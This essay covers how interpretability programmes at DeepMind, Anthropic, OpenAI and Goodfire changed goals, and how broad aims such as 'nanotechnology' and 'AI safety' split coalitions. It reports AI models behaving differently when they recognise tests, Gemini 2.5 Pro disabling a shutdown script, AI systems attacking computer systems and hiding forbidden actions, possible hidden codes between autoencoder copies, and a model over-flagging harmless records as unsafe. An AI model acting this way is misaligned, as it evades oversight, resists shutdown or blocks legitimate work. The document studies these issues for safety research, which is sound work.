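Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but the researchers could not say how much this mattered. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) ask what a lower but still non-zero error means, and how anyone could use it to learn what the technique can do. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much" (*Our Pivot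 To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. One involved a probe, a simple classifier used to detect whether something is present in a model's activations. An ordinary probe works directly on the activations. The researchers built others from a few autoencoder features and expected these to work better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier made of understandable parts should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in its training examples. These probes mostly did no better, and results were also poor on unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen knowledge. As a partial exception, another group's autoencoder probes seemed better than ordinary ones at detecting personal information, though they did worse on the English-only data.

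The team published these negative results in 2025 and cut back its work on the technique. In Lakatos's terms, the autoencoder programme had made a new prediction that failed, which researchers could not have learned from years of lower reconstruction error.

The autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They revealed, for example, that a model has internal signals for whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already had a concept in mind, simpler methods usually worked better.

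The best example came from Anthropic. Its alignment tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers ran the model on one prompt saying that it was in a test and another saying that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference between the two activation vectors. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this single subtraction. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour. They did not think this had happened, but testers need to check for it.

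In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Each project would have a "North Star", a larger safety aim, and a "proxy task", which researchers can test on existing models. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should check whether they had anything that would pass an objective test. They could extend this period once.

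The team gave several reasons for the change. Models had begun to do things worth studying, such as cheating on tasks. Most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that use tools. The error in the autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one component of a network, others partly compensated, which made it hard to measure what the first one did. The team also thought that AGI might arrive within two to five years and particularly valued work that would be useful by then.

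It recommended starting with the simplest method available. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, and the model seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

Researchers can do well on a proxy task and make little progress on the real problem, as with the Army's robotic vehicle in the 1980s. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it is explicitly thinking "I should lie now", which would get an excellent score but miss any serious deception. They recommend continuing to check the proxy against the North Star and replacing it if necessary, which works only if researchers are willing to give up a test they're good at.

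### Anthropic's turn and natural language autoencoders

Anthropic followed a year later, for partly different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had focused on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of networks had proved difficult, but Lindsey put more emphasis on the demand for help with current models.

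Some of the demand for interpretability arose because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People needed to find out why, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

The rest came from a concern that written reasoning was becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This slightly weakens DeepMind's argument for simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the confusion was visible in the text. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will need tools that read activations, even for short-term work.

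Natural language autoencoders are the clearest example of such a tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered vector is close to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it.

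The design is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a passage of text instead of the short list of features. For the Dallas sentence, a sparse autoencoder outputs "Texas" at strength 2 and "city" at strength 1. A natural language autoencoder might produce text saying that the sentence concerns a large city in Texas and that a question about the state is probably coming. The text can describe combinations that have no single feature, and people can read it without a dictionary of 30 million entries.

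The explanations can also be wrong. Training rewards accurate numbers but doesn't directly require the text to be truthful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which an innocent phrase means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they don't train for faithfulness, but in tests on three Claude models the explanations became more informative during training. The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. They then checked these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the new tool did better than those without it, sometimes even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

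That benchmark is close to what a falsifiable version of the 2027 goal would need. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems". If Amodei meant the start of 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal. If he meant the end, it has a little over a year left, and the new priorities probably improve its chances, since he asked for detection rather than a complete explanation.

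### The defence of full reverse-engineering

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which makes two main arguments for full understanding. One is an analogy with debugging. A programmer who looks for a fault by printing messages at various points learns a little from each attempt. With a debugger, which shows what the program is actually doing, the programmer may suddenly see that several basic assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to bring a similar gain when two explanations both fit a model's outward behaviour, as "honest" and "scheming" might.

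The other argument, about future systems, is that developers who don't know why a safety method works also don't know when it will stop working. OpenAI originally gave the same reason for Superalignment. Like that team's four-year plan, the argument is difficult to test on existing models.

Gao also argues that the ambitious approach has made measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the results are harder to compare because his group trained special models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model. He proposes building an interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's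 GPT series, as a step towards larger interpretable models.

In Gao's preferred test, researchers would explain each part of a model, replace the part's real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see whether the model still works. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind that his group can devise. Gao takes this as a reason to work on weaker tests first and raise the standard gradually. DeepMind's researchers could reasonably take it as support for their own view.

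One reader replied that no person could fully understand an AI system, even in principle, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold. Answering even one question with certainty would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The reader did not see why the project should still be called ambitious if Gao would accept strong evidence short of proof.

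Another reader defended Gao with an argument about incentives. If developers train a model until their detector for bad intentions no longer flags it, they may get a model with good intentions or one that hides bad ones better. Pragmatic tools are vulnerable to this because they detect a signal without explaining its cause. A fuller understanding of the model might let developers correct that cause. This is probably the best reason to keep some people on the original goal, though it assumes they can reach it before developers need it.

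### Goodfire's case for single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the starting point of both camps. Researchers had built sparse autoencoders because they believed superposition made single neurons unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, including himself, misread the original evidence.

The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model, InceptionV1, that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. He calls a related pattern "recursive generalization". One neuron in a language model at first detected only the letters "iy". During training it also came to respond to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where the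 two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron was responding to unrelated things.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but he counts 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained version as easy to interpret. In preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function at each end of their activation range. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons readable by its most generous measure. He warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one function, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

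The essay drew enthusiastic reactions online, but Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier, though a year earlier he had praised the field's pace of innovation and growing number of successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, *Media Monitor* reports.

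Both replied before Goodfire published its main experiments on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a larger Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

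- Another model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

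These are real tests, and the second is a small version of the one Gao wanted. With them, Goodfire can answer the charge that it had only a hunch. The third is probably the most impressive, because a vague description would not help much in writing such text.

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the prediction is right 95 per cent of the time whether it fires or not. When the description predicts firing, it will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, because there will be about 50 false alarms for every real case. The small rise in average error is also a poor measure of rare behaviour. A model might do something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, and a method that missed it completely would still look almost perfect on average.

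Hilton's objection also still holds, because Goodfire measures how many neurons have an accurate short description, whereas he is asking how much of the model's working anyone can explain. Explaining one of the model's answers may require many descriptions in a row. If each preserved 73 per cent of what mattered and the losses multiplied, ten descriptions would preserve about 4 per cent. This calculation is crude, since errors may cancel out, but it shows how most neurons could have accurate descriptions while the network remained largely unexplained.

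Anthropic's researchers have not accepted that superposition was a mistake. Turner and colleagues still treated it as the main obstacle in their August 2026 study of a single-layer model. Goodfire also has an interest in the answer, since it has said it rejects the idea that AI must be a black box (*on optimism for interpretability*). The dispute should be easier to settle than most in this field, because other groups can repeat the tests on other models and auditors can try to find planted problems using only neuron descriptions.

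### Learning from evidence or losing a coalition

DeepMind seems to have changed course on sparse autoencoders because of what it learned. The team made a prediction, tested it, published a result that reflected badly on its own year of work, and kept using the technique where it had succeeded. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google. A team inside Google would probably deny this whether or not it was true, but researchers outside the AI companies had also argued for much the same approach.

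The evidence against full reverse-engineering is weaker, because the failure of one tool does not show that the goal is out of reach. Nanda and colleagues accept that this approach might still work with more time. Their decision came partly from what they had learned about autoencoders and partly from a change in what they wanted from interpretability, which was now faster results. Amodei expected the MRI to take five to ten years, so someone who mainly wants results within five years has a reason to leave that project even if it is certain to succeed in year eight.

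At Anthropic, the second change seems more important. Safety staff needed help with incidents and monitoring, and the interpretability team provided it. This is coalition drift, because the company now wants something else from the field. Such drift can be sensible, and it gives the team committed users, which the Navy's planning software also had. But those users care mostly about the models they have now.

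Neither company has withdrawn from interpretability, and the research teams themselves chose to change goals, at least in their public accounts. At Superalignment, by contrast, executives refused requests for compute. Anthropic still publishes basic research, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. More people were also working towards the original goal than DeepMind's announcement might suggest. At the end of 2025, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that pragmatic interpretability had 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers, while its page on *Reverse engineering* gave 100 to 200 for that approach.

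Clearer targets would have made the two explanations easier to tell apart. If a team misses a threshold it set in advance and then changes course, outsiders can see what it learned. Few of the public targets had one:

| Target | Measure | Threshold | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's autoencoder work (2024) | Error in rebuilding activations | None | None | The team |
| Amodei's goal (2025) | Share of model problems detected, with no way to count them | "Most" | "By 2027" | None |
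| DeepMind's proxy tasks (2025) | Success on a chosen task | Varies by project | About two weeks for a first check | The team |
| Gao's interpretable GPT-1 (2025) | Performance when explanations replace activations | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's new priorities (2026) | None for the whole | None | 6 to 18 months | None |

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the teams are mainly following the evidence, a strong result for full understanding should bring some of them back to that goal. For example, if other groups confirm Goodfire's findings, and auditors with neuron descriptions find planted problems that everyone else misses, DeepMind and Anthropic should move people to that work and also report which of their newer methods have failed.

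If the teams are mainly following their companies' immediate needs, such a result would change little. Their horizon of 6 to 18 months would shorten towards the next model release. Researchers who still wanted a complete account would move to universities or to companies such as Goodfire. Anthropic would not report by the end of 2027 whether it had met Amodei's goal.

A new sponsor could also sustain work on the original goal, whatever the two teams decide. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Researchers who remember the 20 per cent pledge would be wise to ask for a commitment that specifies a measure, a threshold, a deadline and who will judge whether it has been met.

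## When partners want different things: brain simulation, nanotechnology and AI safety

A precise milestone does little good if a programme's supporters want different results. Broad promises attract supporters with different aims, because each can read their own aim into the wording.

Suppose the ministry that paid for the winter battery had promised "a revolution in energy storage". Chemists, car makers and the electricity grid company could all support that. The chemists might expect half the budget for new materials, the car makers half for small batteries, and the grid company half for test plants. Their expectations would add up to 150 per cent of the budget, but they might not notice until the ministry divided it.

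A broad promise can still be worth making. If it raises a programme's annual budget from €10 million for one aim to €50 million for several, the original aim gains with a 30 per cent share (€15 million) but loses with a 15 per cent share (€7.5 million). In either case, its supporters are now a minority when the partners divide the next budget, which may matter more than the first year's sum.

### The TSR-2 aircraft

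The sociologists John Law and Michel Callon studied how such coalitions hold together and break up through the case of the TSR-2, a British military aircraft that the government began planning in the late 1950s and cancelled in 1965. In their account, outside supporters give a project money, time and political protection, and expect something in return. Designers, factories and subcontractors have to turn these resources into a working machine. The managers have to satisfy both groups, so they try to become an "obligatory passage point", which means the two groups can deal with each other only through them. Raven (2023), in *You down with O.P.P.?*, describes such a point as a bottleneck in a social or political process, like the Suez Canal.

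The TSR-2's outside supporters wanted different things from it. The Royal Air Force wanted an advanced aircraft that could attack and photograph targets from low altitude. The Treasury wanted one affordable type that could do several jobs. The Ministry of Supply wanted to use the contract to make aircraft companies merge. The Royal Navy already had its own aircraft, the Buccaneer, and would have liked the air force to buy that instead.

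The managers never gained control of the team either. The main contractor, the British Aircraft Corporation, was formed through mergers the ministry wanted, but the government chose the engine supplier itself. Officials and air force officers also dealt directly with subcontractors, so they could ask for better equipment without having to fund it.

When the TSR-2 first flew in September 1964, the team was at last working fairly well, but it was losing outside support. The cost had risen far beyond the early estimates, and Australia had chosen an American aircraft. A Labour government took office in October and cancelled the TSR-2 in April 1965.

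Law and Callon therefore tracked both the commitment of the project's outside supporters and the cohesion of its team. A project can improve on one while it declines on the other, as ISABELLE did when its magnets finally worked. The theory describes failures better than it predicts them, since almost any cancelled project has lost its supporters or its team. But it does draw attention to the managers between the two groups and to whose aims they favour.

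### The Human Brain Project

The TSR-2's managers had too little control, whereas a few managers at the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain, had so much that they could remove one partner's work from the core budget.

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with a planned budget of €1 billion. Hundreds of researchers were to improve understanding of the brain, create an artificial one and develop new supercomputing techniques, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The project's founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that researchers could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The project's *Foresight Report on Future Neuroscience* (2015) describes it as a ten-year initiative in medicine, neuroscience and computing. Doctors could hope for treatments, neuroscientists for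 a way to combine their scattered findings, and computer scientists for machines as efficient as the brain.

An accurate simulation would have served all the partners, but until one existed they had to compete for money. The modellers wanted to build upwards from neurons and their connections. Cognitive neuroscientists, who study how people and animals perceive, remember and decide, doubted that anyone could check such a model without knowing much more about what real brains do.

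In 2014 the Human Brain Project's managers sided with the modellers. They took cognitive neuroscience out of the core research programme and left some of it to "partnering projects", which could no longer claim the same financial support, Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) reported. Critics thought this turned a cross-disciplinary effort into a computer science project, according to the Science|Business article *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*. In July they published an open letter attacking the project's science and management. It quickly gathered more than 800 signatures, Scientific American reported, and hundreds of neuroscientists pledged not to accept the project's money.

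A committee of 27 scientists then examined both sides' arguments. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. In a report published in March 2015, the committee objected to the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, especially Markram. It also told the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

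The European Commission had also reviewed the project's first year. In slides for its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) reports that this review was positive and found that the project had met many of its expected goals. Both verdicts could be right if the Commission's reviewers assessed whether the project was following its plan, while the mediators assessed whether the plan was any good. A sponsor who read only the Commission's review would have had little warning that so many of the scientists it was funding were in revolt.

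The project's board disbanded the three-person executive committee in February 2015, and a 22-member board took over its decisions. The project also restored the cognitive neuroscience subproject, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*. According to *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, Markram called the recommendations constructive and now spoke of a permanent research infrastructure, "a CERN for the brain". Later that year he stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead. Zachary Mainen, one of the critics, still doubted that the new board would make much practical difference.

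Winning the neuroscientists back also cost money. Research Professional News reported that the mediators identified three sources of financial pressure: reduced European Union funding, national agencies' reluctance to join, and widening scientific goals. If a programme adds goals while its income falls, it has to spend less on at least some of its existing ones.

The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had spent about €600 million, of which the European Union paid about €400 million. It left detailed three-dimensional maps of the brain and EBRAINS, an online service with brain data, models and computing tools. Its researchers had also built computer models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, which doctors were testing as a guide for surgery.

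This is a respectable result, but it is much closer to what the critics wanted than to what Markram had promised. The coalition survived because the project largely gave up its most famous aim, which was probably the right decision. Few neuroscientists had believed a complete simulation was possible within ten years, and more money for it might only have produced a larger model that nobody could check.

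### Drexler and the National Nanotechnology Initiative

K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous, but later partners adopted the word without his goal. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "molecular assemblers", devices that would build things by positioning molecules with atomic precision. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarises what he expected from them, including pollution-free manufacture of almost any product, near-immortality and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

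Drexler says he introduced the term "nanotechnology" for this in the mid-1980s. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had already used the word in 1974 for extremely fine machining.

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme across many federal agencies, in January 2000. The initiative defined nanotechnology by size, as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials often have unusual properties. Under that definition, chemists, chip designers and drug researchers qualified, often with work they were already doing. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for the field over four years. Drexler started calling the original goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

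An article in The New Atlantis (2004) that is sympathetic to Drexler argues that politicians believed they were investing in his vision, while the industry aimed for products more like stain-free trousers. If so, Drexler's promise helped raise money for other people's research. It's hard to know what most members of Congress believed, but the 2003 law did call for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a manufacturing method.

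### The chemists' case

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize, was both a leading advocate of a national programme and Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he raised two objections to assemblers. To place one atom exactly, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it, and the "fat fingers" needed to do this would not all fit in so small a space. The fingers would also be "sticky", because their own atoms would bond with the atom they were carrying.

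Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that assemblers did not need such fingers. They would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. The atoms inside each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley then asked what would hold the molecules. If it was something like an enzyme, he argued, it would need water, and chemistry in water cannot produce steel or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would have to describe a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler chose the dry version, a tiny factory whose conveyors and positioning devices would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed.

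Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and something has to guide them all. An enzyme does this by surrounding the molecules. Smalley thought a mechanical arm could carry out only a "very, very short list" of reactions.

Each side then claimed that the other had conceded. Smalley took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler implicitly agreed with him. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley "now agrees" that assemblers could do precise chemistry with tools like enzymes. But Smalley agreed only about assemblers that work in water, and Drexler did not want that kind.

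The chemists had good reasons to leave assemblers out of the initiative. Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing would need a joint engineering effort and could not be achieved by uncoordinated science projects. But nobody had yet carried out its basic operations. An agency could judge a proposal on nanotubes or catalysts by its experimental results, whereas Drexler could offer mainly calculations and comparisons with biology. Smalley could justify spending the money elsewhere without proving that assemblers were impossible.

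His stronger claim, that they could not work at all, was less secure. Chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes function in organic solvents with hardly any water. In 1999 researchers at Cornell used the tip of a microscope to bond a single molecule of carbon monoxide to an iron atom, a simple case of chemistry by positioning. However, they worked at a temperature close to absolute zero, and making one bond is far short of what a factory would have to do.

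The National Research Council, which advises the American government, reviewed the initiative in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such manufacturing systems could carry out, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, or say which line of research was most likely to lead to them. It recommended funding work that could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. The review supports the chemists' priorities but not Smalley's claim of impossibility.

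Smalley also had a political reason for opposing Drexler. Baum reports that Smalley thought speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. This may help explain why so few people wanted to look for a compromise, though it doesn't weaken his chemical arguments. A small budget for experiments on positioning would have suited the evidence, but it would also have linked the initiative to self-copying machines, which its supporters preferred not to discuss.

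### The renamed AI institutes

Like "nanotechnology", "AI safety" can mean many things. People use it for preventing a hiring program from discriminating, stopping criminals from making weapons with a chatbot, and keeping control of systems more capable than any person. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted it to explore this whole range, from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent.

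In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department. The institute would get a new team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and it already worked closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

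The government denied that this was much of a change. Kyle's statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) says that the new name reflects priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, saying much the same. That may be true of the staff's daily work, but it's hard to reconcile with what Sunak had said about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory. It argued that the most advanced AI models were themselves a security risk, because attackers could exploit their weaknesses.

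The narrower remit therefore lost the institute some supporters and strengthened its ties with others. Alignment could easily have been dropped, since a model with the wrong goals is neither a criminal nor a foreign enemy. Kyle kept it in the remit by warning in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute went on to run the Alignment Project for outside researchers, so for alignment, at least, the renaming seems to have done no harm.

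The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns it to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI is also to serve as the industry's main contact in the government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

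MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the renaming as preserving the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both are partly right, because the tests for dangerous abilities continued, but the same office now also had to promote the industry whose products it was testing, which gave it a reason to be careful about reporting bad results.

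In 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and in October the State Department ordered its staff to use it in emails, speeches and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. But the centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

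Two former officials said the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

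Much of the government's new testing in 2026 concerned security or general performance. In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing how well advanced models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the scheme in September. The centre's parent institute, NIST, also launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only it holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Without published results, outsiders can't tell how much of this work bears on whether models do what their developers intend.

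### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Researchers also have reasons to use the word "safety" broadly. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks labelled "safety" measure anything other than a model's general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and calculated one capability score for each model. The score was the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

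Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The usual formula for *n* models, 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), gives 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. Identical orders would give 100 per cent, and opposite orders −100 per cent. The table shows some of the real results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

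| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
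| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists human-written tricks to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and training compute. As a yardstick, they note that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. That is too low a yardstick for correlations with a combined score, which is less noisy than any single benchmark. If 12 benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent, each should correlate with their average at about 84 per cent. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look much like ordinary capability tests, but Chatbot Arena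 looks somewhat different.

The result for scalable oversight also needs careful interpretation, because a higher score on QuALITY alone is no evidence of better oversight. QuALITY is a set of reading questions used in oversight experiments. A strong model will naturally answer more of them correctly, but that doesn't show whether a method helps a weak overseer catch a strong model's mistakes.

Some of the authors had an interest in the results because they had helped create several of the benchmarks that came out well, including WMDP. But they had also helped create ETHICS, which came out badly.

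A benchmark that correlates highly with capability still has value, but the correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety funders could spend their money elsewhere. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mark problems that got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues attribute "safetywashing" partly to companies that want to look responsible and researchers who present capability work as safety work to win grants. In both cases, the broad "safety" label attracts support that may pay for work companies would have done anyway.

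*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do rather than what they know, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. This fits the earlier contrast between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and the benchmarks that test behaviour.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks by testing 53 models on them. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label, though the relation to capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

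One of their examples is BBQ, a popular test for bias. In one question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

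The disagreement is just as clear for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, in which a model judges records of other agents' behaviour, the same model wrongly called 96 per cent of the harmless records unsafe. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was not capable enough to finish the tasks.

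R-Judge's main score can also reward a model that makes no judgement. The score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, which gives 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower.

Wang and colleagues don't think this disagreement makes any of the benchmarks invalid, because they test different behaviour, but it does mean that no single score can stand for "safety". *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that they held up for concrete kinds of harm but much less well for harms that depend on values and context. This supports the institutes' narrower remits, since a test for help with chemical weapons is easier to defend than a test for fairness.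 But those remits are also worrying, because they can leave out serious harms that are hard to measure.

### More support or a weaker aim

The wider meaning of "nanotechnology" almost certainly brought the field more support, since it's difficult to imagine Congress authorising $3.7 billion for assemblers alone. But so little of the money went to Drexler's aim, molecular manufacturing, that a larger total could not have helped it much. Drexler's supporters probably overestimate the loss, because molecular manufacturing would have received very little without the initiative too. The initiative did take the word "nanotechnology" away from Drexler, and it gave well-funded scientists a reason to keep their distance from him.

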